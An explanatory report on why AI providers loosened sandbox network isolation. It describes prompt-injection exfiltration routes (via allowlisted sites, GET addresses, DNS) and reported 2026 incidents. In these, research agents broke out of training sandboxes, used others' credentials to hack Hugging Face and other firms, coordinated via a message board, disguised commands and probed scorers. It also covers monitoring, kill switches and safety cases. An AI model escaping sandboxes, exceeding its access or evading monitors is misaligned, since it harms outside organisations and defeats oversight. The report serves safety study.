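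Other commonly allowed sites also permit more than downloads. Code can download a library from GitHub, but anyone with an account can also publish files there. Public package collections accept uploads too, so a direct connection to one can permit more than a read-only mirror would. OpenAI's preset list for Codex includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, whose owners offer many services besides software downloads. Rehberger thought it quite possible that other sites on Claude's list allowed similar attacks.

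### Read-only requests

A provider can remove some of those functions by limiting the types of request that code may send. Hosted Codex has an option to allow only GET requests, which fetch pages, and HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which retrieve only information about a page or server. Codex then blocks POST and the other types that software normally uses to submit, change or remove data.

The limit would stop an attack that OpenAI gives as an example, in which a bug report contains a command that posts information about a project's latest change to a stranger's server. It would also stop an ordinary file upload like the one in the Cowork attack.

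A GET request can still carry data out in its address, as was possible with OpenAI's 2023 browser. Whether an attacker can collect the data depends on what the receiving site does with it. A GET request is not supposed to change anything on a server, but the sandbox cannot make a site follow that convention.

GET requests are meant only to retrieve data, but Google Forms saved data sent in one during an attack that Willison described in January 2026. Superhuman, an email assistant, could load images from docs.google.com, the domain that hosts the forms. A hidden instruction in one email got the assistant to put the contents of dozens of others, including medical and financial messages, into the address of a supposed image. That address belonged to the attacker's form, so requesting the image saved the data there. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

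The two limits work better together. Code restricted to certain request types can still send data out if it can contact any site, because an attacker can run a server that records every address requested. Data can also get out through an allowlist of well-known sites if one of them accepts uploads from strangers. With both limits, an attacker needs a permitted site that stores what it receives in a GET request and lets the attacker read it. Such sites exist, but there are fewer of them, and a provider can check for this before adding a site to the list.

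### General access

With general access, code can contact almost any public server. Hosted Codex, ChatGPT Work and Claude can all provide it, Claude through a setting called "All domains". The manager's model could then check a supplier's current stock, download any public dataset or test a program against the real service it is meant to use.

The network no longer prevents theft in this arrangement. An attacker can give the model the address of a new server instead of having to find a weakness in a permitted site. Code can also contact that server repeatedly for further commands. A list of forbidden sites offers little protection, because an attacker can register another domain quickly and cheaply.

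Most of the remaining protection comes from the model and the user. Anthropic uses a classifier to look for hidden instructions, limits how long tasks can run, and advises users to stop Claude if it uses data unexpectedly. It calls "All domains" the riskiest option and recommends that cautious organisations start with the network off, then allow package managers, and add individual sites only as needed. This is sensible advice, but the file-service flaw also affected the package-manager setting.

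Users can also limit what an attacker could gain from a successful attack. Willison recommends that any access keys a coding agent can read belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. This does not protect the customers' names, but if the analysis does not use them, the manager could delete that column before uploading the table.

The table compares these forms of access, assuming that the sandbox has no flaw and that the user has not turned on any connectors.

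| Form of access | What comes in | What can go out | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Public software, some of it possibly malicious | Names of requested packages | The packages and the security of the mirror |
| Downloads by the tool layer, known addresses only | Public files, which may contain hidden instructions | Small amounts of data, through the choice of address | The address check, in every feature that can open a link |
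| Network during setup only | Whatever the setup program downloads | Anything in the sandbox during setup, but nothing afterwards | The setup program and everything it installs |
| Allowlist | Anything the listed sites provide | Anything the listed sites accept, including uploads to a stranger's account | Every function of every listed site |
| Allowlist with read-only requests | Anything the listed sites provide through GET requests | Data in web addresses | The listed sites not to store that data where an attacker can read it |
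| General access | Almost anything on the public internet | Anything the code can read | The model's judgement and the user's supervision |

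## Why did providers loosen the isolation?

Judging by their statements, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened the isolation of their sandboxes mainly because code can do more with a network connection. Customers also asked for access, and some got it from other companies first. Competition probably played a part, although neither company has said so. Providers responded to disclosed breaches mainly by fixing the flaws, and there is no sign that a breach led any provider to loosen isolation further.

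### Tasks that need a connection

OpenAI conceded in 2023 that working offline limited its code interpreter. The problem was greater for Codex, because software projects often download libraries and contact other services during tests. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) states that at its launch on 16 May 2025, Codex could use only the project's code and the software the user had installed during setup. OpenAI also advised developers to give Codex reliable tests and an environment close to their own, which was difficult if the tests needed the network.

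Six days later, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to include that it was offline and could suggest software for the user to install during setup. On 3 June, OpenAI let users turn on internet access. Its *Changelog* for Codex lists the purposes as installing and upgrading packages and running tests that need outside resources. These are the most specific reasons either company has given for opening a sandbox to the internet.

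Some of those purposes don't require a connection while the model works. In August 2025, OpenAI made Codex run the standard installation commands automatically during setup if the developer had not written a setup program. OpenAI reported that this cut test failures in new environments by 40 percent. Codex already had internet access during setup, so the change did not loosen the isolation. The case for a connection during the work is strongest when a test has to contact a live service, or when the model discovers halfway through that it needs another library.

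Anthropic tells Claude app administrators that Claude is "most powerful with network access enabled" because it can then install packages, fetch current data and use web services. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this, and the benefit depends on the task.

### Requests and workarounds

OpenAI said in March 2023 that users had been asking for plugins, which would connect ChatGPT to other software, since it launched the chatbot. Some later complaints about the interpreter were more about missing software than the missing internet connection. In *Add gitpython and downloadable models to Code Interpreter?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that two installed language-processing libraries did not work because they could not download the models they needed. The user asked OpenAI to preinstall those models in the sandbox, which would have solved the problem without internet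 access.

Other companies offered a way around the restriction. *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, a commentary on OpenAI's announcement, pointed out that the interpreter's limits mattered only if users didn't bypass them with another plugin. By August 2023, *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B* (Tizkova, 2023) was advertising a plugin that let ChatGPT run any terminal command and use the internet in a sandbox on E2B's servers. Customers who installed it could run code with internet access even if OpenAI kept its own interpreter offline.

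For Codex, the link between complaints and the change is closer. Users in *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies* reported that the agent could not install their projects' libraries and therefore could not test its own changes. Some solved this with a setup program, but for others installation still failed. In a later reply, someone whose wording suggests they work at OpenAI announced "user-configurable network access" and asked whether it helped. OpenAI therefore seems to have known about the complaints and offered internet access in response, though the change came only 18 days after the launch and OpenAI may have started work on it before the complaints appeared.

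Later that June, the setting disappeared from some users' accounts. In the thread *Codex missing internet access controls*, one customer called internet access "the only reason I use Codex over other solutions", and another offered to pay an extra $10 to $15 for it. The setting soon returned, and users concluded that OpenAI had fixed a fault. The thread is good evidence that some customers valued the feature, but OpenAI gave no explanation there, so their protests may not be why it returned.

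Users also kept asking for access after providers had added it. In *Codex with 'unrestricted internet access' are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a user complained that a proxy refused sites outside the usual software collections even on the unrestricted setting, and asked OpenAI to allow true outbound access or review requests for more sites. In *Unable to use OpenAI Responses API shell tool*, a developer on Microsoft's support site wanted to install two packages and fetch some web pages, but the organisation's policy had disabled network access, so the developer asked where to enable it. People notice immediately when a closed sandbox stops them from finishing a task, but they don't see the thefts it prevents.

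### Competition

The evidence that rivals pushed each other to loosen the isolation is indirect and comes mostly from timing. OpenAI gave Codex optional internet access in June 2025. Anthropic let code in the Claude app install packages that September, when ChatGPT's interpreter still could not. ChatGPT gained the same ability within about four months. A company that saw customers comparing the two products would have had a reason to respond.

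OpenAI was aware of the market. When it launched Codex, it described pairing with AI coding tools as "an industry norm", and the customer who chose Codex for its internet access shows that the feature could decide a sale. In 2023, OpenAI had cited its own working paper, which found that language models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them. But none of this shows that a rival's product influenced a decision about network access. The two companies may have reached similar conclusions because their customers had similar problems.

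Competition may have affected when the companies loosened the isolation of particular products, but their later decisions show that it did not force them to match every feature. Anthropic kept its code execution tool for developers offline even though OpenAI's equivalent offered an optional allowlist. Ordinary ChatGPT apparently lost package installation in 2026, while Claude kept it.

### Replacing approval with a boundary

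Claude Code, by contrast, at first ran on the developer's own machine, which already had an internet connection, and relied on the developer to supervise it. The model could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed that users paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users approved about 93 percent of the requests.

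That percentage alone does not prove carelessness, since a careful developer would also approve most requests if most were harmless. Measuring the problem would require a count of the harmful requests that users approved, which Anthropic has not given. Anthropic reports that experienced users approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the model more often while it works. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each step. Anthropic expects this to become harder as models write more complicated commands and users run several agents at once.

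Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox that let commands change files only in the project's folder and denied network access by default. Commands within those limits could run without approval. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. At that rate, a task that had interrupted the developer 50 times would do so about eight times, leaving more attention for each request. The reduction does not show that fewer harmful actions got through.

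The argument for letting models work unattended for longer is that risk depends on both the chance of a failure and the damage it can do. A person who reviews commands reduces the chance only while paying attention, but a sandbox limits the damage even when no one is watching. Anthropic writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight." For example, if the worst outcome is that the model ruins a copy of a project, the developer can let it work for an hour and inspect the result at the end.

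Anthropic presented this as an improvement in both safety and convenience. In October 2025 it announced the web version of Claude Code partway through an engineering post about sandboxing. Willison, in *Claude Code for web*, found it interesting that Anthropic framed the launch as part of its security strategy. Safety and convenience overlap here, because a developer is more likely to leave an agent running if its mistakes cannot spread.

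In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, a deceived employee's prompt got Claude Code to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. This showed how little the other protections might do without a boundary. A classifier that compares the model's actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Anthropic therefore saw the result as a reason for limits in the environment, which apply no matter who gives the instruction.

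In such a case, the network restriction would have to stop the theft, because Claude Code's sandbox normally lets commands read files. But Anthropic designed the proxy to request the user's approval for unfamiliar sites, and an employee who already trusted the prompt might well approve the attacker's address. The restriction therefore protects reliably against deception only if the deceived person cannot lift it on the spot.

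This reasoning explains why Anthropic reduced human approval, but not why providers opened sandboxes to the internet. In Claude Code, the sandbox made network access stricter. There may still be an indirect link, because internet access is more useful to an agent that works unattended for longer and cannot easily ask someone for a missing file. At launch, a Codex task took between one and 30 minutes and the user could not correct the agent partway through, so one missing library could waste the whole run.

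Removing approval prompts also makes an internet connection more dangerous. If a provider removes the prompts because the sandbox is closed and later opens the sandbox, the reason for removing them no longer holds. In the attack on Cowork, the user did not have to approve the upload, and the allowlist permitted it.

### Did breaches loosen the isolation?

A breach means that isolation failed, not that the provider decided to relax it. The table separates the main repairs from the main product decisions.

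| What the provider did | What came before | Effect on isolation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closed the DNS route out of ChatGPT's sandbox | Discovery of the flaw, by OpenAI and Check Point | Tighter |
| Amazon closed the DNS route out of AgentCore | Outside reports, a withdrawn fix and a change to the documentation | Tighter, after seven and a half months |
| Microsoft repaired Copilot's container and host | Lahav's report | Tighter |
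| Anthropic made Cowork's proxy reject other customers' credentials | Reports by Rehberger and PromptArmor | Tighter |
| OpenAI offered internet access in Codex | Complaints that offline work failed | Looser |
| Anthropic launched file creation in the Claude app with network access | No known breach | Looser |
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work with apparently open access | No known breach of that product | Looser |

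In each of the disclosed cases, the provider eventually closed the route. Amazon first weakened its promise of isolation to match the faulty sandbox, but later closed the route too. Anthropic's February exercise also led to an argument for stricter limits. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its own agents got past network restrictions.

Package installation in ordinary ChatGPT may be another example of tightening. OpenAI might have withdrawn it because its models had exploited a flaw in a package mirror in July 2026, but the timing is the only evidence.

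Breaches did not stop the loosening either. The companies repaired particular flaws but kept releasing products with more access. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work just over three months after Check Point described the leak in ChatGPT. Anthropic launched Cowork with the file-upload route still open, although Rehberger had reported it in October 2025. This record covers only public incidents, so a private one could have influenced a decision in either direction.

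### A reasoned trade or erosion?

Of the companies' decisions, OpenAI's on Codex looks most like a reasoned tradeoff. OpenAI kept internet access off by default, citing "elevated security and safety risks", and gave users who turned it on an allowlist and a way to block uploads. Altman spoke of "complex tradeoffs" in the announcement that Willison quoted. The original 2023 restriction was also explicitly an *initial* tradeoff, part of OpenAI's policy of releasing features gradually and learning from their use.

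Anthropic has given the fullest general defence of looser isolation. It says that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while each increase in capability and access has raised the possible damage. Anthropic also argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, more is lost by not deploying them, which favours adoption if engineers can limit the damage. Claude now routinely gets access that could take down one of Anthropic's internal services, which the company would have rejected "out of hand" a year earlier. But in April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release, so its reasoning does not always favour deployment.

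The same reasoning can also weaken isolation over time. As a model improves, isolation keeps more useful work out of reach, which gives the provider a new reason to grant access even if the possible damage has also grown. The provider earns revenue from the more capable product, while customers bear much of the loss if their data leaks. A series of small concessions, each with a plausible benefit, could erode isolation without anyone deciding to abandon it.

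Some of the safeguards, such as Anthropic's advice to watch Claude and stop it if necessary, also depend on users' attention, which the company found unreliable even in developers. A warning to the shop manager is therefore a weak replacement for a blocked connection. Other safeguards in the app do not depend on attention. On individual plans, for example, Anthropic disabled public sharing of conversations that contain files from the feature.

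Codex's optional internet access was a reasoned trade-off, since OpenAI stated its purpose and chose a cautious default. ChatGPT's package installation is harder to defend that way because OpenAI neither announced it nor explained its purpose. ChatGPT Work's open default looks more like an erosion of isolation than Codex's optional access does, because users get the larger risk without choosing it. Commercial pressure is a plausible explanation for that default, but no internal document or statement confirms it.

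In 2023, OpenAI set no test for when to loosen the interpreter's isolation. Anthropic advises teams to expand access as they build "confidence", but it sets no test for that either. A team could gain that confidence from months without a visible problem, even if data had leaked unnoticed.

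## What happened when AI agents crossed the boundary themselves?

In the leaks from ChatGPT, AgentCore and Copilot, an outsider had to start the attack. In other cases, most of which came to light in 2026, AI models got out of a sandbox or into other people's computers on their own while trying to finish a task. The sandboxes were ones AI companies use internally to train and test models, often with safeguards reduced, not consumer tools such as ChatGPT's code interpreter.

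Companies reduce the safeguards so that a test can measure everything a model can do. In a typical cybersecurity test, the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a "flag", hidden text that proves it got in. A released product would refuse many such requests, so the company switches off the filters and relies on the sandbox to keep the attack away from real systems, with few other protections if the sandbox fails.

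### A misconfigured test in 2024

OpenAI described an early and harmless case in its 2024 system card for o1, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to ZME Science, which quotes the system card, the test required o1 to exploit a flaw in a program. The model instead read the flag from a container's logs, a solution that neither OpenAI nor the contest's organisers had anticipated.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had misconfigured the container network. It said its test system had stayed secure because the system did not rely on the container or the virtual machine for protection. In 2026, models that took similar shortcuts got into other companies' computers.

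### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which a model must develop a working attack on a piece of software. Each agent worked on a task in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to communicate with the others. They could install software from a package mirror, which was connected to the internet. The agents got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the mirror, then used credentials they found on the public internet to enter Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

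According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a cluster, a group of linked computers. By 19 July, they also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

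Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, after a security alert, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents, and it announced the connection on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used the mirror as a message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

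OpenAI's technical report describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method.

The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that many agents kept going because of this mistaken belief, so the two accounts agree more than they first appear to.

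### Why the agents kept going

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

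Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs used to produce the research model that led the attack.

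The agents also influenced one another. One paused because Hugging Face was outside its task, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. As in a prompt injection, the agent followed instructions that did not come from its user. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

### Two months of warnings

The first sign came during training on 8 May, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it tried to break into the mirror to reach the files, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the mirror asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the mirror to get online. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

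On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the mirror unavailable. OpenAI then removed the shared credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

The people in charge of the July response did not know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. Flaws in the mirror let the agents out, but after their first successful connection in May, OpenAI had more than six weeks before the July attack to stop them from getting out again.

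Much of this history depends on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company limited the outside review to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the official period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the training runs in May or the later break-in at OpenAI.

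The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and accepted free use of its models but no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one command it ran. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs that its monitors read.

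### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment, had misunderstood each other about network access and left the connection open. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so Claude mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

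In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target and attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

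The models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic thinks newer models may be behaving better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

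Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. That description is fair for the open connection, but less so for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company.

Claude was also less cautious because its instructions falsely said it had no internet access, much as ChatGPT did not treat DNS lookups as a transfer of data in Check Point's test. Anthropic says Claude might have behaved differently if the instructions had said it was online.

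The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic could have found the evidence in its own records about three months sooner. The first two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the activity either.

### DNS again

On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through a mistake in the DNS configuration. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports this in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, based on OpenAI's 18 November policy statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Russian outlet The Insider adds in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that the model used DNS lookups to contact an outside chatbot, and that a monitoring system caught it.

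Exactly seven months earlier, OpenAI had finished closing a DNS route out of ChatGPT's sandbox. That fix did not protect the separate system where it trained models, and OpenAI's work on that system after July had also left a gap.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Cause | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of o1, 2024 | Network misconfigured by mistake | Logs inside the test system |
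| OpenAI training with web access, May 2026 | Access granted on purpose | Hugging Face, with other people's credentials |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July 2026 | Flaws in a supporting service | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems |
| Anthropic's tests, April to July 2026 | Network left open by mistake | Three outside organisations |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September 2026 | Mistake in the DNS configuration | An outside chatbot |

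OpenAI had given the agents a connection in the May cases with web access, so these cases are evidence of what agents do with one rather than of failed isolation. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for it. On 26 May, agents found six more exposed credentials online and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. Closing the connection would have prevented this, but OpenAI had opened it because some tasks needed the web.

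A company can find a connection left open by mistake if it tests the sandbox before each run. A previously unknown flaw in a package mirror is much harder to find, so the better protection is a second barrier that still works if the mirror fails. If the company gives an agent internet access on purpose, it has to limit what the agent may do with the connection and monitor how the agent uses it.

Several other incidents are harder to classify because the public accounts give little detail. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under a new OpenAI disclosure policy. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* describes an internal model that posted results on GitHub although its instructions told it to use Slack. It also mentions ROME, an agent that secretly opened outside connections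 during training to mine cryptocurrency.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California is suing OpenAI and that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The count is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and such incidents need not involve a failed sandbox. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, for example, describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them.

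### Pauses and tighter containment

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model five days later. According to the journalist Alex Heath, quoted on the AI blog thezvi, OpenAI also paused training of its upcoming model Astra for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

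Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, says that Anthropic also paused some training.

OpenAI removed the package mirror from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one flaw should no longer be enough to reach the internet. When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no internet access.

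OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack these new defences. The models' findings included ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Such attacks are a tougher test than checking whether an ordinary connection fails, but they showed that the rebuilt sandboxes had flaws that capable models could find.

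### Catching and stopping an agent

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it improved them using what it learned from that incident. The September incident is stronger evidence that monitoring works, because a monitor caught it as it happened.

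In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a job needs Control Room's permission each time it requests output from a model. After an order to stop, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone or something decides to stop the job. In July, agents were online for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to them, so faster detection would have helped much more than a faster shutdown. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says that the rest of a job may continue after Control Room cuts off the model. A program that an agent had started on another company's server might therefore keep running. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no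 figures on how often it has used the system.

Every research job that uses agents must now have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. It acknowledges that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

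On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo will publish its findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not conclusions merely because they are unfavourable.

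### Do clearer instructions help?

Anthropic tested whether models would leave a sandbox when escape was easy. According to Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents*, the test, called Siren, has 1,700 scenarios with deliberately weakened barriers. Some tasks are impossible with the materials inside the sandbox, but useful files and passwords are just outside it. The model also gets notes urging it to finish quickly, but they don't give it permission to leave.

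Mythos 5 misused the outside material in 25.8 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 percent. The newer models did so in 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Anthropic then described the sandbox to the models, gave them clear rules and a way to report problems, and asked them to stop if something was missing. With these changes, five of the six models had no cases of misuse, and Mythos 5 misused the material in 0.1 percent of scenarios.

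This supports Anthropic's view that clearer instructions could have prevented some of the incidents in its own tests. However, along with the improvement, two of the models completed about nine percent fewer tasks. Anthropic also says the results do not measure real-world risk, because it built the sandboxes to be easy to escape.

### What this means for ordinary products

None of these cases shows a model breaking out of ChatGPT's code interpreter or the Claude app. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says its product safeguards would have blocked what Claude did.

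These are the companies' own tests and judgements. A behaviour that appeared in 1 percent of runs would still appear in one run out of 10,000 after a hundredfold reduction, and a popular product handles many more tasks than a test does. But few users ask a model to attack software or let it work for days on a problem it cannot solve.

The spreadsheet case from May is the closest to everyday use. The shop manager's sales table could easily link to a supplier's online price list, which a closed sandbox cannot open. The right response is to ask the manager for the file, but the agent in training tried to break into the package mirror instead. Consumer sandboxes can also have package mirrors, as ChatGPT's did in January 2026.

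OpenAI cut off its most advanced models' internet access during training in the autumn, while ChatGPT Work still appeared to give code open internet access by default. OpenAI says its research settings differ from its products' settings because models in development may not have finished safety training. Users of ChatGPT Work therefore depend heavily on that training and on monitoring to keep an agent out of other people's systems.

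## Does a model confined to a sandbox count as an agent?

The model that tried to break into OpenAI's package mirror in May 2026 failed, so it changed nothing outside its sandbox. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether the word refers to how a system behaves or to what it can affect. People who argue about this often mean different things by agency, so it helps to divide the idea into parts and check each one separately.

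### Four parts of agency

A system has more agency if it pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its actions based on feedback, keeps working without supervision, and affects the outside world. It can do some of these things without the others. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agency as a spectrum and gives a chess program as an example of limited agency. The program is built to play well, but it can only make moves in the game.

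Suppose a shop manager asks a model in a closed sandbox for a program that predicts umbrella sales, and supplies last year's monthly figures to check it against. The model's first twenty versions fail. One cannot read the dates, another puts the months in alphabetical order, and a third runs out of memory. The twenty-first comes within 5 percent of last year's figures, and the model returns it.

The model pursued one goal through all 21 runs. A tester could confirm this by checking that it returned to the forecast after fixing the memory problem. To test its use of feedback, the tester could swap one error message for another and see whether the next version changed to match. The number of runs between the manager's messages measures how long the model continued without supervision. The effects outside the sandbox were small. The manager received a forecast and a program, and the provider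 used some computing time.

Network isolation mainly limits the model's effects outside the sandbox. It also removes some feedback, since the code gets no replies from other machines. Other restrictions limit different parts of agency. A cap on the number of runs limits how long the model can work unsupervised, and erasing the workspace makes it harder for the model to pursue a goal across sessions.

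| System | Many steps towards a goal | Feedback | Without supervision | Outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | The opponent's moves | For one game | The board |
| Language model without tools | Within a reply | The user's messages | For one reply | Through the user |
| Model in a closed sandbox | Yes | Also the results of its code | Up to the provider's limit | Through the user and returned files |
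| Model in an open sandbox | Yes | Also replies from other machines | Up to the provider's limit | Also any machine that accepts its requests |

In this example, the manager chose the goal, and the model chose the intermediate steps, such as reducing memory use, without asking. Some people would reserve the word "agent" for a system with goals of its own. But a model's choice of steps can be dangerous even when a person sets the goal. In the May case, OpenAI gave the agent a spreadsheet to complete, and the agent chose to attempt a break-in as a step towards completing it.

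### The case for calling it a tool

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, quotes a distinction between tools and agents proposed by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then summarises the result for a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or reject.

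The model carries out 21 actions inside the code sandbox and then gives the manager a summary. Calling the model a tool means treating those actions as part of its calculation, like the routes that Google Maps considers and discards. This is reasonable as long as the actions affect nobody else.

Researchers have developed in more detail the idea of limiting an AI's effects, but none of the main proposals is a defence of commercial code tools. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They were concerned with one that is more intelligent than people and might have flawed goals, and they found considerable challenges in controlling even this limited system.

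Gwern lists several difficulties with oracle AIs from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An oracle might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Its operator could also misuse it even if it worked as intended. Writers in the oracle tradition therefore support restricting what a system can do directly, but they do not treat the restricted system as harmless.

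*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes organising advanced AI as a collection of services that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Acquiring extra computers or preventing its own shutdown would not help a translation service translate a page, so training it to translate better should not encourage either behaviour. Drexler argues that this holds however intelligent the service is. Developers can also control a system at its boundaries without understanding how it works inside, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have.

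The forecasting job fits this description fairly well, since it has a clear end and limits on time and memory. But Drexler's argument also relies on specialisation. He compares optimised AI systems to a race car, which cannot carry a busload of passengers, and says that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. The model in a code sandbox, however, is a generalist that can translate, plan routes and write malware.

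Drexler also warns that combinations of services could produce agent behaviour that nobody intended. He does not rely on isolation as a general solution either, and one of his section titles is "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed".

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would not be an agent. Their methods include training it towards an objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world and restricting it to counterfactual queries (questions about hypothetical situations), to reduce the risk that it develops agency or influences the world in subtler ways. One proposed use is helping people build more intelligent AI safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

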